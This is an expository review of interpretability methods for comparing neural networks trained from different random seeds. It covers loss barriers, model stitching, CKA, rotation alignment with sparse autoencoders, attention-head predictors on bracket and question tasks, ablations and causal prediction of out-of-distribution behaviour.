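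The evidence for distinct clusters of BERT models is stronger, because differences in neuron order are unlikely to explain the barriers between them. Juneja and colleagues ran a matching algorithm on the neurons within each head, and it found no better match than the original order, although it could have missed one.

### Stitching one model onto another

A barrier doesn't reveal where in the network two models differ. Stitching can, because it tests one layer at a time. The researcher runs an input through the first $l$ layers of model $f$ and passes the result to the layers after $m$ in model $g$:

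$$g_{>m}\circ\varphi\circ f_{\le l}.$$

The connecting function $\varphi$ can leave the vectors unchanged or be a small trained layer that translates them. If the combined model still does the task well, the later layers of $g$ can use what the early layers of $f$ produce.

Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, took the 10 best and 10 worst of the 100 BERT models on the lexical overlap part of HANS and stitched them together in all 190 possible pairs. They used no connecting layer because the models started from the same pretrained weights. Joining two models at an early layer barely reduced accuracy on MNLI. When the models were joined more than three quarters of the way through the network, accuracy dropped clearly if one was a high scorer and the other a low scorer, but barely fell if both came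 from the same group.

The two groups differ mainly in the last few of BERT's 12 layers, and ordinary MNLI examples are enough to show it. They may agree in the early layers only because fine-tuning changed those layers very little. Brown and colleagues chose models from the extremes of the range and did not try to sort models automatically, so their result doesn't show whether the 80 runs in between form groups or a continuum.

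Stitching together networks with different initial weights requires a trained connecting layer, but success with a trained layer is weaker evidence of similarity than success without one. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) joined a late layer of one small image network to a much earlier layer of another and still got high accuracy, although layers at such different stages of processing should not be interchangeable. They suspect that the connecting layer finds some other input that leads to the right answers, instead of recovering the representation that the second network normally uses.

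### Similarity scores

Researchers can also compare two models' internal vectors directly. A common score is centered kernel alignment (CKA). Let $A_{fg}$ be the table of covariances between the entries of $f$'s vectors and the entries of $g$'s, over the same inputs. Then

$$\text{CKA}=\frac{\lVert A_{fg}\rVert_F^2}{\lVert A_{ff}\rVert_F\,\lVert A_{gg}\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The score is 1 if one set of vectors is a rotation of the other and 0 if the two sets are uncorrelated. In Brown and colleagues' experiment, CKA separated the high-scoring and low-scoring BERT models in the same late layers as stitching did.

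Two models can still have a high CKA score when only one of them represents a feature the task requires. Suppose model $f$ represents word overlap with a variance of 10 and, independently, word order with a variance of 1. Model $g$ represents the same word overlap and nothing else. The numerator of CKA is $10^2=100$ and the denominator is $\sqrt{10^2+1^2}\times 10\approx 100.5$, so the score is 0.995. But only $f$ has the information needed to tell "the doctor visited the lawyer" from "the lawyer visited the doctor".

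Braun, Grant and Saxe (2026), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, showed mathematically that a pair of two-layer linear networks can have similar representations but compute different functions, or compute the same function from dissimilar representations. This flexibility is limited in networks that tolerate noise in their weights, which must use task-specific representations.

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) proves that representational similarity guarantees functional similarity, which seems to contradict this. But it defines representational similarity by how well the whole input can be reconstructed, a much stronger condition than a high CKA. The guarantee also covers only what can be computed from the vectors, not which of that information the rest of the network uses or in what order.

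### How much a rotation explains

McCann used a sparse autoencoder to test how much of the difference between seeds is a rotation. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild another model's internal vectors from a dictionary of features, with only a few active at a time. If an autoencoder trained on one seed also works on another, the two models may share features.

At first it failed badly. McCann scored it by explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for always guessing the average vector. Applied to another seed, the autoencoders scored below zero at every internal site of the two-layer bracket model and in most layers of Pythia-70M, for which McCann used nine seeds. McCann then found the rotation $R$ that best maps one seed's vectors $A_N$ onto the other's $A_0$ for the same inputs:

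$$R=\arg\min_{O^\top O=I}\lVert A_NO-A_0\rVert_F.$$

After this single correction, explained variance rose to between 0.976 and 0.990 in the bracket models and between 0.85 and 0.99 in Pythia. The rotations looked random, as did those that Theus and colleagues found by a quite different method, weight matching.

Any comparison of raw directions between seeds is therefore unreliable. It is less certain that the models share individual features. In the bracket model, the autoencoder scored between 0.94 and 0.98 even on random noise with the same mean and covariance as the real vectors, so much of the recovery could come from matching the overall shape of the data. A more demanding test is whether a feature responds to the same inputs in both models. In Pythia, the average correlation between a feature's responses in two seeds rose from below 0.08 to between 0.25 and 0.44 after rotation, which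 is still far from a match.

Comparing components gives even less support to the claim that seeds differ only by a rotation. McCann aligned four bracket models with a fifth and removed each of the ten components (eight heads and two feed-forward blocks) one at a time. The models' outputs were nearly identical, but the damage from these removals correlated at only 0.52 to 0.69 between models. The weights didn't match either, even after a search over reorderings, rescalings and rotations.

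With ten components these correlations are rough, and a poor alignment could have lowered them, but they still suggest that models trained from different seeds divide the computation differently among their components. The models could be running the same algorithm in different circuits, or different algorithms that produce similar residual vectors. Distinguishing these would require tracing the intermediate quantities, as Li, Guo and Andreas did for permutations. A rotation can bring two models' features into the same coordinates, but it doesn't show which earlier values each model used to compute them.

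### What each method needs, costs and can miss

None of these scores has a natural cutoff for calling two algorithms different. One way to find a cutoff is to test the methods on networks whose algorithms are known. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes how to build such networks. The researchers first learn several human-readable transformer programs for one task and check that they differ. They then train ordinary networks of various sizes to carry out each program. A good comparison method should group the networks by program, not size.

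| Method | Needs | Cost | Can miss or mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpolation | models with a shared start | about ten tests per pair, no training | misses models that connect but answer differently; mistakes optimizer effects for strategies |
| Alignment, then interpolation | knowledge of the architecture's symmetries | a search, sometimes with brief training | mistakes a poor alignment for a real difference |
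| Stitching without a connecting layer | models with a shared start | one test per layer and pair | misses differences that leave familiar answers intact |
| Stitching with a trained layer | training data | training for each pair of layers | misses differences that the new layer makes up for |
| CKA | the same inputs for both models | one pass through each model, then a short calculation | misses weak but decisive features |
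| Rotating activations | the same inputs and vectors of equal width | one batch of inputs and one calculation | misses differences in which components do the work |

The number of pairs can matter more than the compute each pair takes. Ten models make 45 pairs, and 100 models make 4,950. Juneja and colleagues needed 114 GPU-hours to interpolate between all their MNLI models, compared with about 500 GPU-hours to fine-tune the 100 QQP models. Alignment adds compute for every pair, though not always much. Theus and colleagues trained each GPT-2 alignment for a quarter of a pass through the data, compared with five passes for each model.

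## Predicting a model's rule from its attention on familiar inputs

A loss barrier can suggest that two models differ, but it doesn't show which rule either one follows. A researcher who already has some candidate rules can test for them with much less computation by running each model on inputs where the rules give different answers. For the bracket models, the string `())(` is enough to separate Equal-Count from Nested. A larger set of such strings shows how consistently a model follows either rule.

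The test works only if researchers know the candidate rules. Li and colleagues chose strings to separate two rules and found a third, First-Symbol, only because they looked at which strings each model rejected. If they had recorded only whether each model scored above or below 50%, they would have counted the First-Symbol models as leaning towards Nested.

### Searching for inputs that divide the models

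One way around this is to search for inputs on which trained models disagree, without first naming any rule. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, did this with nine classifiers of handwritten digits. In the simplest version of their method, the score of an image $x$ for models $A$ and $B$ is

$$c(x)=\min\{p_A(y_a\mid x),\ p_B(y_b\mid x)\},$$

where $p_A(y_a\mid x)$ is the probability that $A$ gives to label $y_a$. If one model reads an image as a 7 with probability 0.9 and the other reads it as a 3 with probability 0.8, the score is 0.8. Golan and colleagues started from random noise and changed the image little by little to raise the score. Nobody has to decide which label is right, because two models that give different labels can't both be following the same rule.

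Bracket strings can't be changed gradually, but random search would work well. About one in six random strings of 20 brackets has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets without being properly nested, so it separates the two rules. A researcher could collect the strings on which the models disagree and look for what they have in common.

This search can only find differences among the models at hand. If every seed had learned Equal-Count, they would agree on every string, and the search would give no sign that a model could learn Nested. The models may also disagree only on inputs that nobody cares about. For example, many of the images that Golan and colleagues produced looked like noise to people.

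### What counts as a hierarchical head

Both tests require running the models on unfamiliar inputs, but a researcher sometimes has to judge a model before knowing what those inputs will be. Both rules give the same answers on familiar inputs, so those answers don't show which rule a model has learned. The internal computations may still differ, so Li and colleagues asked whether attention patterns on familiar strings could predict which rule a model would follow on unfamiliar ones.

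A model's attention on familiar inputs may not predict its rule, because what a component does can be as ambiguous on those inputs as the rule the whole model follows. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a neuron that makes a translation model choose the masculine form in Spanish. If every doctor in the training data is a man and every man is a doctor, the neuron could be responding to "doctor" or to "male", and it would behave the same on every training sentence either way.

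Li and colleagues' bracket models produce their label at a marker after the last bracket. The researchers measured how much each head attends from that marker to each bracket in the string. They call position $j$ a violation if the nesting depth there is negative. A head tracks violations on a string if some threshold $t>0$ separates the two kinds of position, so that its attention $a(j)$ satisfies

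$$a(j)\ge t\quad\text{exactly when}\quad o(j)<c(j),$$

or else satisfies $a(j)\ge t$ exactly when $o(j)\ge c(j)$.

The familiar string `))(((()(` has five opening brackets and three closing ones. The attention values below are invented. They don't add up to 1 because each head also attends to the markers at the start and end.

| Position | Bracket | Depth | Violation? | Head A | Head B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
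| 1 | `)` | −1 | yes | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 2 | `)` | −2 | yes | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| 3 | `(` | −1 | yes | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| 4 | `(` | 0 | no | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 5 | `(` | 1 | no | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| 6 | `(` | 2 | no | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 7 | `)` | 1 | no | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| 8 | `(` | 2 | no | 0.03 | 0.04 |

Head A tracks violations on this string, because an attention threshold of 0.1 separates positions 1 to 3 from the rest. Head B attends to closing brackets. It gives more attention to position 7, a non-violation, than to position 3, a violation, so no threshold can separate violations from the other positions.

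A head counts as hierarchical if it passes this test on at least 80% of the strings that contain both kinds of position. Nested strings have no violations, so every familiar string with both kinds of position has the label False. A model could reject all of these strings by comparing the counts, without locating violations, so a head that does locate them might be a sign of Nested.

Li and colleagues found two main kinds of hierarchical head. Violation-detecting heads always attend more to violations. Sign-matching heads attend to violations if the last bracket is a violation, and to the other positions if it isn't. The last bracket in the example has a depth of 2, so a sign-matching head would do the opposite of Head A. Of the models with a hierarchical head, 81% had only sign-matching heads, 9% had only violation-detecting heads, and 8% had both.

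No model had a hierarchical head in its first layer. This makes sense because a head can't sort positions by depth until an earlier layer has computed the depth, and in the input to the first layer, each position's vector holds only its own bracket and its place in the string.

### How well the heads predict the rule

For the 180 models with two or three layers, Li and colleagues predicted that a model would score above 50% on unfamiliar strings if it had at least one hierarchical head. Of the models with such a head, 96% did score above 50% (a precision of 0.96). About a third of the models that scored above 50% had no head that passed the test (a recall of 0.68). In these models, a hierarchical head is therefore a reliable sign of Nested-like behaviour, but the lack of one is much weaker evidence against it.

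They also tested predictions on held-out models, using the AUROC, which is the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen Nested model above a randomly chosen model of another kind, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5. The table compares the head test with two other predictors. One uses simple attention statistics, such as the largest attention weight and the share of attention on the last tenth of the string. The other uses only the hyperparameters (depth, number of heads and weight decay).

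| Predictor | Random held-out models | Models from an unseen setting |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Hyperparameters alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

In the first column, hyperparameters predict best because depth and weight decay strongly affect the rule. Knowing only that one-layer models never follow Nested is enough to classify a third of the population correctly. In the second column, Li and colleagues held out all 30 models with one combination of depth and weight decay. Those models differ only in their seeds and number of heads, and the number of heads has no significant effect on the rule, so the hyperparameter predictor has almost nothing to rank them by.

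A predictor based on hyperparameters must give two models with the same configuration the same score, however different their rules are. Telling such seeds apart requires measuring something inside the models or testing them on unfamiliar inputs. For that purpose, the 0.73 and 0.75 are more relevant than the 0.85 and 0.88, which are partly due to the easy one-layer cases.

The attention statistics did slightly better than the head test, although they do not use nesting depth. A researcher could make these predictions without understanding what the heads do. But both methods require more than familiar inputs. To train a predictor on the statistics, someone must first test many models on unfamiliar strings, and the head test requires knowing the Nested rule.

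### The same test on English questions

For the 79 question models, Li and colleagues searched the first three of the six layers for heads that attend to the main clause's auxiliary just before the model writes the question. A head qualified if it gave that word more than 0.2 of its attention on at least 80% of familiar sentences. All 79 models have the same configuration, so hyperparameters could not help with the prediction. The AUROC was 0.76 for the head test and 0.72 for the attention statistics.

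The head test had a precision of 0.76 and a recall of 0.85, and 59 of the models had a qualifying head. These figures imply the following counts.

| | Favors the main clause's auxiliary | Favors the first auxiliary |
|---|---|---|
| Has a qualifying head | 45 | 14 |
| Has none | 8 | 12 |

Of the models that have the head, 76% favor the main clause's auxiliary, compared with 40% of the others. However, predicting each model's rule from whether it has the head is correct for 57 of the 79 models, while predicting "main clause" for every model would be correct for 53.

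The ambiguity that Lee and colleagues describe may be one reason for the 14 false alarms. In every familiar question, the main clause's auxiliary is also the first auxiliary, so a head that attends to the first auxiliary would pass the test even though its attention would be evidence for the opposite rule. The bracket test is less prone to this problem because tracking violations requires more than following Equal-Count does.

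### Removing the heads

A head whose attention predicts a model's rule does not necessarily help carry out that rule. To test whether these heads do, Li and colleagues made every head in the bracket models attend equally to all the positions available to it, then measured how often the models still rejected the unfamiliar strings.

Models with violation-detecting heads rejected fewer of these strings, as expected if those heads help carry out Nested. But models with sign-matching heads rejected more, so those heads had been suppressing the rule that their presence predicts. Flattening one head at a time gave the same results, as did replacing each head's attention with its average pattern.

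This reversal applies to heads that Li and colleagues classified by their attention on unfamiliar strings. When they used attention on familiar strings instead, as the prediction test does, the ablation tended to lower OOD accuracy for both kinds of head. The two classifications differ because some heads change their behavior, including a quarter of the heads that matched signs on familiar strings, which consistently favored violations on unfamiliar ones. The heads used for prediction may therefore support Nested more often than the reversal suggests.

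Removing the qualifying heads from the question models changed the average score on unfamiliar questions by less than one percentage point, and every model still answered every familiar question correctly.

A head might predict a model's rule without carrying it out. Once an earlier layer has computed the depth, the model could use it to apply Nested without the head, which would then be a by-product. Li and colleagues suggest that sign-matching heads may be by-products of this kind, or that they may malfunction on unfamiliar strings. They compare their approach to genetics, where researchers link red hair to a different tolerance for painkillers. Hair colour can help predict how a patient will respond even though it doesn't cause the response.

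The ablations also show that removing a head and testing the model only on familiar strings could hide the model's dependence on that head elsewhere. Flattening attention lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, and its effects on familiar and unfamiliar strings had a correlation of just 0.24. Li and colleagues think backup circuits may compensate on familiar strings but become unreliable on others.

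### Why attention can vary while the answers stay the same

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, explain mathematically why attention patterns can be a poor guide to a model's algorithm. Their transformers, like those of Sharma and colleagues, predict the next symbol in strings with several types of bracket. A model can choose a closing bracket in many ways, the obvious one being for a head to attend to the last unclosed bracket.

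Consider a two-layer transformer whose first layer passes on only the type and depth of each bracket. Let $u_{\text{open}}$ and $u_{\text{close}}$ be what a matching pair contributes to the sum that the second attention layer collects, and let $v$ be everything else in that sum. If someone inserts $\beta$ copies of the pair into the string, the sum becomes

$$v+\beta\,(u_{\text{open}}+u_{\text{close}}).$$

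The model then rescales this vector to a fixed length. If the pair's contributions don't cancel, they swamp $v$ as $\beta$ grows, and the model loses track of which bracket is still open. So a model that is right at every length must satisfy

$$u_{\text{open}}+u_{\text{close}}=0.$$

This is the balance condition, and Wen and colleagues also proved that a transformer of this kind can satisfy it and predict perfectly. The condition constrains how pairs cancel but hardly limits where a head attends, so even uniform attention can satisfy it. For example, in the string `[()`, the square bracket might contribute $a$, the opening round bracket $b$, and the closing one $-b$. The sum is $a$, which identifies the square bracket as the one to close next.

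Training produces this variety in practice. For each architecture, Wen and colleagues trained models from 40 random initializations and measured the sum of squared differences between their attention patterns on one string of 16 brackets. The average was 2.20 for models with position information and 2.27 for models without it, compared with 2.85 for randomly generated patterns. The trained models' patterns therefore differed nearly as much as random ones, even though every model was at least 97% accurate. When the researchers fixed the first layer's output to type and depth, the average fell to 0.24, so much of the variety seems to depend on what information the first layer can pass on.

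The result may explain why the head test misses a third of the Nested-like models, since a model can check nesting with almost uniform attention. Models that do have hierarchical heads also need to be interpreted with caution, because a model's rule does not determine its attention pattern. Li and colleagues found a link that training tends to produce in their setting, but it could be different in another.

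A measure of the whole computation can be more predictive than a single attention pattern. Among models with the fixed first layer, larger violations of the balance condition were associated with lower accuracy on strings of 400 to 500 brackets, about 16 times the training length. When Wen and colleagues added a training penalty that pushed models towards balance, accuracy on long strings improved.

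### Prediction without causal proof

Li and colleagues defend their approach as instrumentalism, the view that a theory should predict observations and need not describe what is really there. On this view, it doesn't matter whether a head carries out Nested, as long as its presence predicts how the model will treat new strings.

*Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues, 2026) compares predicting a model's behavior on unfamiliar inputs from measurements on familiar ones to estimating the risk of heart disease from cholesterol. The researchers measured how much image classifiers compress the images of each familiar class, then used this to predict which of two published versions of a model would adapt better to new classes. They were right in 73% of cases, while choosing the version with higher accuracy on the familiar classes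 was right in 37%. But when the unfamiliar inputs were blurred or noisy pictures of the familiar classes, that accuracy was the best predictor. A marker that works for one kind of unfamiliar input can therefore fail for another, and without a causal account it is hard to know in advance which kind one is facing.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that success on a test is informative about other situations only if the test rules out explanations that would pass it and fail elsewhere. The question heads' attention on familiar inputs doesn't meet this condition, because attention to the first auxiliary and attention to the main clause's auxiliary are identical on every familiar question.

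The best experimental support for causal features comes from *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025). They predicted whether Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct would answer a question correctly after a change such as a new currency symbol or added typos. In one task, the model must decide whether an item's price lies between two bounds. An algorithm for this checks whether the price is above the lower bound and whether it is below the upper one, and earlier research had located the results of these two checks in a model's vectors.

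Their main method, counterfactual simulation, has three steps:

1. Run the model on the new question and record the vector that should hold the intermediate result.
2. Insert that vector into the model's runs on familiar questions that it answered correctly.
3. Check whether the answers change as the algorithm implies. If they do, predict that the model's answer to the new question is right.

With a different currency format, counterfactual simulation had an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.63 for the model's own confidence. It was the best method on 8 of 10 kinds of unfamiliar question, and it improved the average AUROC by 13.84% over earlier methods. On familiar questions from the MMLU exam, it did slightly worse than confidence, scoring 0.79 against 0.81. The exam covers so many subjects that nobody has a good description of a single mechanism behind the answers.

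These results are compatible with those of Li and colleagues because the two experiments predict different things. Huang and colleagues examine the model's internals as it processes the unfamiliar question and predict whether one answer is correct, whereas Li and colleagues use only familiar inputs to predict which of two equally valid rules a model follows. Huang and colleagues also found features in early layers that had a strong causal effect on the answer but predicted its correctness poorly, probably because the model computes them whether or not it answers correctly.

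The causal evidence a researcher needs therefore depends on the purpose. A correlation that has held in other seeds trained the same way is enough to guess which of 50 seeds follow Nested. But to change a model's rule, or to apply the predictor to a new architecture, the researcher needs to know what the head does.

### Sorting many seeds before analysing a few

These methods suggest a way to study seed variation without taking every model apart:

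1. Train many seeds with the same settings.
2. Run all of them on inputs that separate the known rules, and search for further inputs that divide the models within each group.
3. Look for finer groups with other cheap signals, such as attention statistics, errors early in training, the measures for Clock and Pizza networks, or loss barriers.
4. Analyse one typical model from each group in depth.
5. Repeat the most informative intervention from that analysis on several other members of the group.

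With 100 seeds in three groups, this takes three full analyses instead of 100. Training curves could also help identify runs that are merely late. *Latent State Models of Training Dynamics* (2023) describes training runs as sequences of a few hidden states and finds "detour states" related to slower learning and greater sensitivity to the seed.

The last step matters because models in a group can give the same answers for different reasons. Suppose a researcher sorts the bracket models by their answers alone and picks one Nested model to analyse. Flattening attention may strengthen the rule in a model with a sign-matching head but would weaken it in one with a violation-detecting head, so the researcher's conclusion would be false for part of the group. If 20% of a group works differently from the rest, checking five randomly chosen members will miss all of the different ones 33% of the time.

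The procedure also assumes that models fall into distinct groups. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025), a study of explanations for equally accurate models, notes that explanations can vary continuously and that their average may not match any actual model. BERT's scores on HANS varied in much the same way. Analysing several models along the range would then be better than picking a "typical" one. Runs that keep switching rules are also a problem because they have no fixed group.

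Even the in-depth analysis can fail if the researcher checks it only on familiar inputs. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained two-layer transformers on strings with 20 types of bracket, then simplified the second layer's attention, as researchers often do to interpret a model. When they kept only four dimensions of the vectors that determine attention, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket structures. On new structures, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model often made different predictions. Another simplification, which put all attention on the highest-scoring position, did slightly better than the original on deeper nesting. An explanation based on either simplified version would have wrongly predicted the original's behaviour.

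For large language models, the main obstacle is getting several seeds of the same model for the first step. Developers rarely release them, though *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* names the Pythia and OLMo 2 families as options for such work. Li and colleagues also expect single heads to matter less in larger models, so a test that looks for one head that reveals the rule may not work even with several seeds.
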